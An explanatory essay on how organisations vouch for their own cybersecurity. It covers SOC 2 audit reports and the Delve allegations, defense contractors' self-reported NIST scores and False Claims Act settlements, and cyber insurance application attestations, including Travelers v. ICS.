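A hospital that sends its payroll data to a cloud company can't test that company's network itself, so it will usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In the report, the vendor describes its security and an outside accountant gives an opinion on it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private professional association, sets the criteria and the standards for the examination. No regulator approves the report and the law doesn't generally require one, but many large customers refuse to buy without it.

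### The parts of a report

A report normally has four main parts:

- In the auditor's report, a licensed accountant explains what they examined and gives an opinion.
- In management's assertion, the vendor states that its description is accurate and that its controls meet the criteria.
- The system description is the vendor's own account of its service, staff, software and security measures.
- A list of controls, meaning the specific safeguards the vendor claims to have, matches each one to the AICPA's criteria.

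The vendor can add comments at the end, for example to explain a failure, but the auditor's opinion doesn't cover them.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests and their results.

Suppose a payroll company says it removes departing employees' access within one day, and 60 people left during the audit period. The auditor picks 25 of them, compares their departure dates with the access logs, and finds that two kept their access for a week. The report will list both as exceptions. The auditor may still give a clean opinion if they judge that other controls limited the risk. A customer who reads only the opinion won't learn about the two former employees.

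A SOC 2 report combines a self-certification, which is management's assertion, with a third-party audit, which produces the auditor's opinion. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) that the report is not a certification. She says it provides the same level of assurance as a financial audit and that state law allows only licensed accountants to do the work. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, writes that a report confirms that particular controls worked during a particular period but does not guarantee security, and this is true even of a properly done report. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, so he has an interest in persuading buyers to look further, but his description is accurate.

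### From the vendor to the customer

The payroll company hires and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. The company also chooses the service and period the report covers, and which of the AICPA's five categories to include: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is the standard choice. The company could leave out availability, even though the hospital needs the system to work on payday. It can also exclude its hosting provider's controls and refer customers to that provider's own SOC 2 report.

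Many vendors prepare for the audit with compliance software, which can collect evidence from their systems automatically so that the auditor doesn't have to sort through dozens of screenshots. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), dozens of companies now sell such tools, and some refer their clients to accounting firms. An auditor who depends on those referrals has a reason to please the software company as well as the vendor.

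The auditor gives the report to the payroll company, whose sales staff send it to the hospital under a nondisclosure agreement. A security analyst at the hospital should check the scope, the dates and the exceptions, and look for safeguards that the payroll company expects its customers to operate. For example, the hospital may have to tell the payroll company when one of its own administrators leaves.

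The analyst can then send a questionnaire or ask for further evidence, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into the system. The hospital therefore gets much more information than a car buyer does, and it can refuse to sign. It has less leverage once it has moved its data, and a small clinic may have little leverage even before then.

### Restricted use and the public version

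A SOC 2 report is a restricted-use report, but it usually names classes of reader rather than individual companies. These typically include the vendor's customers and business partners, prospective customers, their advisers and regulators. Readers must also know enough about the vendor's system and services to interpret the report.

The main concern is that someone unfamiliar with the payroll company will misread the report. They might not realize that it leaves out the company's mobile app, or that a safeguard works only if the customer does its part. The nondisclosure agreement is meant instead to stop customers from passing on network diagrams and lists of failed controls that could help an attacker.

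A nurse whose salary data is on the payroll company's servers is not on the list, though a breach could harm her directly. The vendor can publish a SOC 3 report for her and the rest of the public. This general-use report contains the auditor's opinion, management's assertion and a short account of the system's boundaries, but leaves out the full system description, the list of controls, and the tests and results. Public readers therefore lack the evidence they need to question the auditor's opinion, such as the finding in the payroll example that two former employees kept their access.

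### SAS 70 and the "certified" label

Accountants originally wrote reports like these for other accountants. When a company outsources its payroll, its financial auditor has to decide whether the payroll figures are reliable. Under Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which the AICPA issued in 1992, one auditor could examine the payroll provider and report to the auditors of all its clients, so that those auditors didn't each have to visit the provider.

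SAS 70 had no fixed list of security criteria. Providers chose their own objectives, which were supposed to concern financial reporting. Data centers and software companies still advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", and buyers often treated the phrase as a general seal of approval. The research firm Gartner warned in July 2010 that a SAS 70 report did not prove security, continuity or privacy compliance.

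The AICPA introduced separate reports in 2011. SOC 1 served the original purpose, and KPMG's *Beyond compliance* notes that financial auditors now often use SOC 1 reports in place of their own detailed testing of clients' accounting software. SOC 2 covered security and related subjects, and SOC 3 was for the public. Unlike SAS 70, the new rules also required a written assertion from management, so the vendor had to vouch for its controls itself as well as pay an auditor to examine them.

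Vendors kept advertising their reports after the change. Pawlicki objects to "SOC certification" badges because they imply that every company has passed the same examination, when the scope differs between companies. A badge also lets a vendor make a public claim while showing the evidence only to selected readers.

### What a misled customer can do

If the payroll company's claims turn out to be false, the hospital's first recourse may be to terminate the contract or sue for breach of contract, but software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. A hospital that pays $120,000 a year and loses $2 million in a data breach might recover only $120,000 unless the contract has an exception or the hospital can prove fraud.

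If the contract requires specific safeguards, a missing safeguard is a breach. If it requires only an annual SOC 2 report, the vendor can argue that even a poor report meets that requirement. The hospital could also sue the vendor for misrepresentation, although many states limit negligence claims for financial loss between parties to a contract.

The hospital has no contract with the auditor. In states that follow section 552 of the Restatement, the report's restricted-use wording could help the hospital sue over a careless examination, because it names existing customers among the report's intended users. The same wording would weaken a claim by a lender or investor who had obtained a copy. Some auditors make prospective customers agree, before seeing the report, that the auditor owes them no duty.

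An auditor who signed without doing any tests could face a fraud claim, as Stern's auditors did. The hospital would still have to show that it relied on the report, which could be difficult if nobody there had opened it.

The hospital remains responsible to its own employees and regulators. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones facing liability. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a vendor that deceived the public with a security badge, and state accountancy boards can discipline licensed auditors, but neither action would necessarily compensate the hospital.

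### The Delve allegations

The startup Delve sells compliance software and arranges for accounting firms to examine its clients. Its founders went through Y Combinator, a well-known startup program, in 2024. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company raised $32 million in 2025, and one founder told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries.

In late December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. The email also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was writing the reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He called the claims "falsified" and assured them that the incident did not affect the validity of their reports.

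An anonymous author published a much longer set of allegations in March 2026. DeepDelver (2026) says in *Delve* that they work for a Delve client and investigated with people at other clients. They analyzed 575 leaked files, consisting of 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard.

DeepDelver found the same awkward sentence about endpoint security software in 493 of these 494 reports. It found other shared passages at similar rates, including a grammatical error in 492 reports. These counts strongly suggest a common template, but they don't measure how similar the complete reports were. They therefore don't establish the best-known allegation, as Chio describes it, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical.

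A template for the system description would not prove much, since the vendor is responsible for it and compliance companies sometimes help draft it. The test results are more troubling because they should be the auditor's own work. DeepDelver says all 259 Type 2 reports gave the same test procedures and conclusions, and that in every one the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls. One of these was deleting the data of customers who leave, which the reports said could not be tested because no customer had left.

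Suppose each of the 259 companies independently had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers during its monitoring period, which seems high for young software companies. The chance that none of them lost a customer would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. Copied text is a far more likely explanation. Copying alone does not show who wrote the text, or whether an auditor did some testing and then described it badly.

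DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's conclusions while the spaces for the client's description, network diagram and signature were still blank. An auditor can't reach a genuine conclusion about a system before learning what it is. Delve reportedly told one client that its drafts were only a starting point, which would be reasonable if auditors later replaced the text. DeepDelver replies that finished reports matched the drafts except for the auditor's digital signature, and gives two clients' reports as examples. That comparison is the strongest part of the case. An investigator with access to the auditors' working papers could settle the matter by looking for records of the tests.

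DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's software offered clients ready-made evidence to submit, including minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and a list of ten default risks in place of a risk assessment. DeepDelver's own company accepted inaccurate policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. DeepDelver therefore has firsthand knowledge but also a motive to blame Delve.

Delve has denied the allegations and published an article asserting that "no two audit reports are the same". That claim is hard to reconcile with the leaked drafts unless the final versions differed substantially. In late May, Chio described the allegations as unproven.

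Y Combinator asked Delve to leave in early April, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). This was a business partner's decision, not a finding about the audits. Delve was also facing a separate accusation of selling another startup's open-source software as its own.

Delve has since been sued over a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits gig workers to train AI systems. ComplianceHub lists five suits over the breach. One of them, a proposed class action in federal court in Texas, names Delve and another company, Berrie AI, alongside Mercor. Delve had previously certified Berrie's compliance with certain industry standards, according to a news story carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. The plaintiffs are individuals, not business customers who received a report from Berrie. If their claim against Delve depends on such a report, they will have to explain why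 a court should protect people the report was not written for.

Chio's account mentions no criminal charges and no action against an auditor's license, and neither seems to have followed since.

### Why customers did not notice

Confidentiality partly explains why the duplication went unnoticed. A customer with one report cannot see that hundreds of others contain the same test results, and a nondisclosure agreement generally stops it from showing its copy to another company. The duplication became obvious only when the leak made it possible to compare the reports. Even then, different logos and company names shifted the text across pages, so DeepDelver had to search the wording by computer.

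Secrecy made it harder for most customers to compare reports, but a large company that bought software from several Delve clients could have compared the ones in its own files. DeepDelver also says that some clients let visitors download finished reports from their public security pages.

Some of the alleged faults were visible in a single report. One of the four untested controls was that the company maintained cybersecurity insurance. The stated reason for not testing it was that no cyber incidents had occurred, which makes no sense, because an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy. A customer who noticed this would have had good reason to call the auditor.

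Many customers may not have read that far. DeepDelver recalls that "quite a few enterprises" never looked at the report from DeepDelver's company and just ticked a box. Others sent questionnaires and asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer honestly without putting sales at risk, and it lost several deals while those reviews dragged on. So customer scrutiny worked in some cases, at least in that suspicious buyers walked away, but they had no reason to warn the next buyer.

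This is one anonymous client's experience and is weak evidence about customers in general. Oliver likewise complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the profession has turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise", but that is an accountant's judgment, not a survey finding.

Researchers would also find it hard to establish whether vendors with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches. These vendors tend to sell to large customers, which may make them more attractive to attackers and more likely to disclose an attack. They may also have spent more on security before hiring an auditor. A fair comparison would have to account for these differences and for the scope of each report, which researchers usually can't see.

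The vendors were best placed to notice false evidence. If the allegations are true, a company that accepted minutes of an imaginary board meeting knew they were false, whatever it believed about the auditor. But it wanted the sale, and reporting the problem would have cast doubt on its own report. DeepDelver's company kept quiet about false answers that Delve's software had given to a customer's questionnaire.

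Someone with access to many SOC 2 reports could compare them in confidence to find repeated tests. This is more practical than publishing every report in full, which would have exposed them but also shown attackers which controls had failed. Publishing SOC 3 reports would not have helped, because those reports leave the tests out.

### Peer review

An accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations must normally undergo peer review every three years. It hires another accounting firm to inspect a sample of its work.

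Accountants had noticed the problem before DeepDelver's post. In the Journal of Accountancy's February article on "fast and easy" reports, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some high-volume providers that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo differs. The journal's publisher, the AICPA, represents accountants who compete with those providers, but O'Brien's complaint closely resembles the later allegations.

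Guidance issued in April addressed auditors' deals with software companies. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) explains that such a deal can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's ability to choose the scope and timing of the work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

In May the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 examination is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who finds unrealistic deadlines or other warning signs should often select about five examinations led by different partners, then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests may show that the firm did not follow professional standards. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders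 of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

Five reports would be plenty to catch a firm that gave every client the same one, but a firm that copied only some of its reports would be harder to catch. If the reviewer picks five at random from a large number, the chance of picking at least two copies of the same template is 81 percent when half the reports are copies and 26 percent when a fifth are. The AICPA's instruction to look into a firm's software and deadlines first should improve the chance of catching the copying, since it gives the reviewer other reasons to be suspicious.

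A reviewer who finds substandard work can give the firm a worse rating, and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check completed examinations. The program can also terminate a firm's enrollment (AICPA, 2026). But peer review doesn't cover an unlicensed person who pretends to be an accountant, or a firm that never enrolled. Pawlicki says both break state law if they sign fraudulent reports, so the states would have to act against them.

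Customers may not learn the outcome of an auditor's peer review. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends looking up the auditor in the AICPA's database and asking for its peer review report. But Secureframe's *AICPA Peer Review* points out that a firm can choose to hide its results, in which case the database shows little more than the period the review covered. A hospital could still insist on seeing the review before accepting a vendor's SOC 2 report, and treat a refusal as a warning.

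### Proposed changes to the criteria

The AICPA is also revising the Trust Services Criteria, which auditors use to judge a vendor's controls. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that comments on the draft are open until January 15, 2027. The previous revision, in 2022, left the criteria unchanged and updated only the accompanying guidance, according to EY (2022).

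In November the AICPA proposed changes to a second set of criteria, which govern how a vendor describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A more specific description would help a customer tell whether the report covers the service it is buying. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is separately revising the general standards for examinations of this kind. It had not approved a final version by August (Bright Defense, 2026, *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*).

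The association has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The word "certification" may cause the same misunderstanding that Pawlicki wants to correct for SOC 2, so buyers will need to ask what the examiners tested.

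Better criteria would help customers whose vendors hire careful auditors. They would help much less when the auditor signs without testing, because a software company could put the new criteria into a template as easily as the old ones. Customers depend on peer reviewers who compare reports, and on state boards willing to take away a license, to protect them from such auditors.

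## Defense contractors: security scores reported to the government as a buyer

The US Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Like the hospital that sends payroll data to a cloud company, the department shares sensitive information with suppliers whose networks it mostly doesn't inspect. It asks many of them to grade their own security and report the result. But the government has legal remedies that private customers rarely have. If a supplier knowingly lies to get paid, the government can recover three times its losses, and an employee who exposes the lie can collect a share.

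### How a contractor works out its score

Much of the information that defense contractors handle is restricted but not secret, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The government calls it controlled unclassified information. Contractors that hold it must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since November 30, 2020, they have generally also needed a score in a Defense Department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, to win a new contract.

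Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points. For each requirement it hasn't met, it loses five points if the gap could let an intruder seriously exploit the network or steal data, three if the effect is confined to part of the system, and one if the effect is limited or indirect. Deductions can total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

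Imagine a machine shop that makes brackets from Navy drawings and falls short on six requirements:

| Shortfall | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't scan for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Doesn't review its security logs | 5 |
| Requires a second login step only for remote users and administrators | 3 |
| Encrypts data, but with software that lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Has never tested its plan for responding to a breach | 1 |
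| Lets new staff reuse old user names | 1 |

The shop's score is 110 − 18 = 92.

Most requirements are all or nothing, so a safeguard that is three-quarters finished normally earns no credit, even if the shop has a plan to finish it. But the shop can count a requirement as met if the problem is a "temporary deficiency" that it is already fixing. If the unvalidated encryption is an isolated case and the shop has a plan to replace it, it can report 95 instead of 92. Two honest people could therefore differ by a few points, but they are very unlikely to differ by a hundred.

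The department sees little of how a contractor reached its score. Under the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the contractor reports its total score, the date of the assessment and the date by which it expects to reach 110. It doesn't have to send the list of requirements it failed. Under its assessment method, the department assigns "Low" confidence to such a score because the contractor produced it. Officials can raise the confidence to "Medium" by reading the company's security plan, or to "High" by examining evidence such as scan results and watching the safeguards work.

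The Department of Defense may order these deeper checks when a program's importance warrants them, but it can't check every contractor. Its assessment center had 40 assessors when the scoring rule was new, according to Inside Defense's *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance*. Contractors could update their scores as often as they liked, though the center's director warned them that officials would see the whole history. The public can't see the scores or their history because only approved users can open the database.

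### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim. In 2025 the penalty ranged from $14,308 to $28,619. A contractor that sent 100 false invoices could owe at least $1.4 million in penalties, on top of damages.

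"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Carmakers face a stricter rule, since they can break the law by carelessly issuing a false certificate.

The government usually builds its case around the contractor's invoices, because a security score is not a request for payment. It argues that a contractor makes a false claim if it requests payment under a contract that requires certain safeguards, knowing that it lacks them.

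The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal and receives 15 to 30 percent of whatever the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can usually pursue it alone.

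This partly makes up for how little the buyer can see. The machine shop's security manager knows whether anyone has scanned the network, and may know what score the company reported. At a company with only private customers, the same manager would have no share to collect, and the customers might recover no more than a year's fees. (California's frontier AI law likewise protects employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them a share of any penalty.)

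### Materiality after Escobar

A contract may contain hundreds of requirements, and the government doesn't care equally about all of them. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager, died of a seizure after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents later learned that few of its staff were licensed to provide counseling. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, under codes for specific kinds of treatment and staff.

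The Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if its description of a service is misleading because it omits a violation. But the violation must be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. A requirement isn't automatically material because it is called a condition of payment. The Court rejected the idea that a health contractor commits fraud merely by using foreign staplers when the government told it to buy American ones. The Court also said that full payment of a claim by a government that actually knows of the violation is very strong evidence that the requirement isn't material.

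A contractor that reported a false security score might argue that an accurate one would have made no difference if the Defense Department kept paying companies that openly reported negative scores. In a survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, the average reported score was −25 in 2022 and still −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

The argument has a weakness, because a company that reports 104 when its real score is −12 prevents the department from deciding whether to accept the risk or withhold its most sensitive drawings. A federal judge in California accepted similar reasoning in 2019, when the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne tried to have a whistleblower's cybersecurity suit dismissed. Aerojet had told the government about some of its shortfalls, but the judge thought the government might have acted differently had it known their full extent. The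 company settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of trial, so a jury never decided the question.

### The MORSECORP settlement

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a security score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

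Differences in judgment can't explain a gap of 246 points. A company that scores 104 has lost 6 of the 313 points it could lose, while one that scores −142 has lost 252. To lose that many, MORSECORP must have missed at least 56 of the 110 requirements, even if its failures were all on the most heavily weighted ones.

The company also admitted that until January 2021, the month it reported the score, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. The department's method doesn't allow an assessment without a plan. If the company used any plans to calculate its score, they were therefore new.

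Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, reported the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He sued in January 2023, six months after the consultant's warning. MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000, or 18.5 percent. The government complained that it had paid for security it didn't get, and the Justice Department's announcement mentions no stolen data.

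The published admissions don't establish that anyone at MORSECORP knew the score was false when the company submitted it. They are much more damaging for the period after July 2022, when the company had the consultant's figure but did not replace the old one. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the case the first settlement under the Act based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment.

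A cynical contractor might decide not to hire a consultant, because bad findings would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. The Act discourages this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is harder to prove more than carelessness against a company that never looks closely.

### Two other settlements from 2025

Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles the university's research contracts, agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a lawsuit brought by two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a campus-wide score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment, and that a laboratory doing cybersecurity research for the Pentagon had gone without antivirus software for years.

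The corporation settled without admitting liability. Georgia Tech had argued that the government told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. If true, that would be a strong defense after *Escobar*. The government may have accepted much less than it did from MORSECORP partly because it doubted it could win on that point, though this explanation isn't in the public record.

Aero Turbine, which maintains military jet engines, and its private equity owner agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.75 million after giving a software company in Egypt access to files containing restricted defense information. The companies reported the problem themselves, without a whistleblower, and the Justice Department gave them credit for doing so and for cooperating. The Act can therefore encourage a company to report its own violations, at least when it fears that someone else will report them first.

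### What CMMC changed in November 2025

A 2019 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general had found that contractors did not consistently protect controlled information. The department responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which was meant to verify compliance and not just ask about it. After years of revision, CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025. GAO describes three levels:

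| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, or an accredited outside company if the information is defense-related, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that needs extra protection | 134 | Defense Department assessors, every three years |

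The department planned to phase in these rules over three years. In the first year it would rely mainly on self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and it would begin general use of outside assessors on November 10, 2026. It expected about 35 percent of its contractors to need an outside assessment at Level 2 and about 2 percent to qualify for self-assessment at that level.

At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. This person, called the affirming official, must be responsible for compliance and have the authority to vouch for it. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that a signed affirmation is a representation to the government. The official doesn't have to test the network personally, but signing without asking anyone could look like reckless disregard.

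CMMC also made a high score more valuable by setting a minimum. Under the 2020 rule the department set no minimum, so a contractor could honestly report −50 and still compete for work. A contractor now needs at least 88 to qualify even conditionally at Level 2, and then has 180 days to fix the remaining gaps. It can postpone only one-point requirements and the fix for unvalidated encryption. The machine shop's 92 clears the minimum, but the shop would have to start scanning, review its logs and extend the second login step to everyone before it could qualify.

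A shop with a true score of 70 would now lose the contract if it reported that score. This resembles the earlier example where a more valuable sale made lying to a regulator worthwhile. An outside assessor would have limited the temptation to lie, although the contractor would choose and pay that assessor, as a software vendor does for a SOC 2 report.

### The suspension of outside assessments

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the phase that would have made outside assessments the general rule four months later. It kept the self-assessments and announced a 60-day review. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work.

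Cost is a serious objection. GAO reports that the department estimated an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, and that small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry. In March, GAO had also criticized the department for not planning for a shortage of outside assessors.

By contrast, Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in August that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) wanted to refine the program instead.

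The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors would have paid for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising. Among other questions, the department asked whether self-assessments improve security in practice (Holland & Knight, 2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The July notice had set no date for resuming outside assessments.

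Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, and the department says it will do some assessments itself during the suspension. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that contractors still risk enforcement action. With most outside assessors gone, the department depends more on the False Claims Act to keep contractors from reporting false scores.

### Whether the penalties made scores honest

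The settlements don't show this, because they include only detected cases. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under the Justice Department's civil cyber-fraud initiative, which began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), and some of the nine did not involve defense. The small number of cases could mean that few contractors lie or that few get caught.

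Triple damages deter a calculating company only if it thinks detection is fairly likely. Suppose a false score brings in $1 million that the company would not otherwise have received, and the government recovers $3 million if it finds out. The company profits on average from lying if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Penalties for each invoice and the threat of losing future contracts lower that threshold, while settlements for less than triple damages raise it.

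Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reports that the inspector general's audit found failings by contractors and also found that the department often hadn't verified compliance. These findings are discouraging, but they don't test the scores because they date from before contractors had to report one.

Government assessors later listed the requirements that contractors most often failed. The top two in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) were validated encryption and multifactor authentication, which requires a second login step. A company that claimed a perfect 110 but missed all ten listed requirements would actually score between 74 and 78, depending on how much partial credit it earned for those two. Errors of that size could easily come from misreading a technical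 standard. The list also leaves out the scores that companies had claimed, so it doesn't show how many were inflated.

In CyberSheath's survey, the average reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Over the same year, the share of contractors extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

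That pattern would appear if companies had begun to inflate their scores once a high score mattered. It would also appear if they had improved their security and, while preparing for outside assessors, learned how demanding the requirements were. MeriTalk also reports that only 67 percent of respondents had submitted a score. CyberSheath profits when contractors doubt themselves, and none of these figures comes from checking reported scores against evidence.

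No public audit seems to have checked contractors' own scores against the government's for a representative group, so the claim that penalties made reporting honest remains unproven. The department could test it by comparing the two scores from each "High" assessment, which starts with the contractor's own score and ends with the government's. But it tends to choose companies whose work is especially important or risky, and those may not be typical. If it picked 400 contractors at random for the assessments it plans to run during the suspension, it could estimate the share with badly inflated scores to within about five percentage points.

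## Cyber insurance applications: security statements made to an insurer

Cyber insurance can cover the cost of restoring data, lost business, lawsuits and ransom demands. Before selling it, the insurer asks about the applicant's defenses, and a senior person at the company signs the answers. The usual penalty for a false answer is having to cover the losses from an attack without insurance, whereas a defense contractor that inflates its security score may have to pay the government three times what it lost.

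The company addresses this attestation to the insurer, which is the main party relying on it. Unlike Ultramares, the insurer can therefore easily show that the company meant the statement for it.

### What the applicant signs

Travelers' *CyberRisk Application* (2019) lists 17 network security measures, and the applicant ticks a box for each. Three concern multi-factor authentication, which requires a second login step. The applicant doesn't have to attach evidence that any of the measures work.

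The signer declares that the answers are true and complete to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry" and, in most states, agrees that Travelers may rely on them. The applicant company also promises to report material changes. Travelers' *Multi-Factor Authentication Supplement* (2023) is more detailed, with separate questions about administrators' access to backups, servers and network equipment. The signer must state whether the person in charge of IT security helped complete the form.

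An insurer that dislikes an answer can refuse the applicant, charge more or cover less. The cyber insurer At-Bay says in a flyer that it can typically offer full ransomware coverage to companies with multi-factor authentication, even large, high-risk ones. A good answer may have little effect on price. One underwriter quoted in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs".

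### When a false answer voids the policy

State law determines when an insurer can rescind a policy. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties* requires the false statement to appear in the policy or the written application. The insurer must also show either that the applicant meant to deceive it or that the statement materially affected the risk or the insurer's decision to accept that risk.

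An honest mistake can therefore be enough to void a policy. In a life insurance case published on FindLaw, a federal appeals court quoted the rule that a misrepresentation can do so "even if innocently made". Insurers have an easier case to make than the government does under the False Claims Act, which excuses honest mistakes. A signer who made proper inquiries could still argue that they vouched only for their own knowledge and belief.

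The materiality requirement gives applicants some protection. Traub Lieberman, a law firm, describes an Illinois case in which a driver left a second car off an application. The insurer would have charged 35 percent more had it known. The appellate court still refused to let the insurer rescind the policy, because the insurer had not shown that the risk was higher or that it would have turned the driver down.

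### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers in March 2022. Its president signed both the application and a separate attestation about multi-factor authentication (MFA). According to H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter that summarized Travelers' court filing, ICS affirmed that it used MFA for remote access to email and for administrator accounts, whether people logged in from inside or outside the network. Reed Smith (2022), a law firm, adds servers and network equipment to the list. Travelers issued a $1 million policy that took effect on April 4.

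In May, ransomware attackers got into an ICS server. Travelers investigated and found that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, as Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports. On July 6, Travelers sued to rescind the policy, arguing that it would not have issued it if it had known this.

ICS gave up within two months. In late August the two sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with each paying its own legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2022). They agreed that no coverage would be available "to any person or entity", so a customer who sued ICS over the attack could not have collected from the policy either.

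Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether the president had lied, misread the questions or trusted a badly informed colleague. In *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, Bortnick and Meer describe a careful stipulation in which Travelers "asserted" that it had relied on incorrect statements. The case therefore illustrates well what an insurer can do, but it is a poor legal precedent.

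Travelers also had a warning, because ICS disclosed during the application process that attackers had used an administrator's username and password to break into its systems in December 2020. ICS said it had since improved its security. MFA is the standard defense against a stolen password, so this applicant's answers about MFA deserved a closer look. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* makes the general point that failing to validate such attestations is costly for both parties.

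### Hamilton's refused claim

The City of Hamilton, Ontario, received no payout for another reason, and none of the published accounts describe its application as false. On February 25, 2024, ransomware attackers disabled about 80 percent of its network and demanded roughly C$18.5 million, which the city refused to pay. By July 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on response and recovery, including more than C$14 million on outside experts, according to CP24 (2025).

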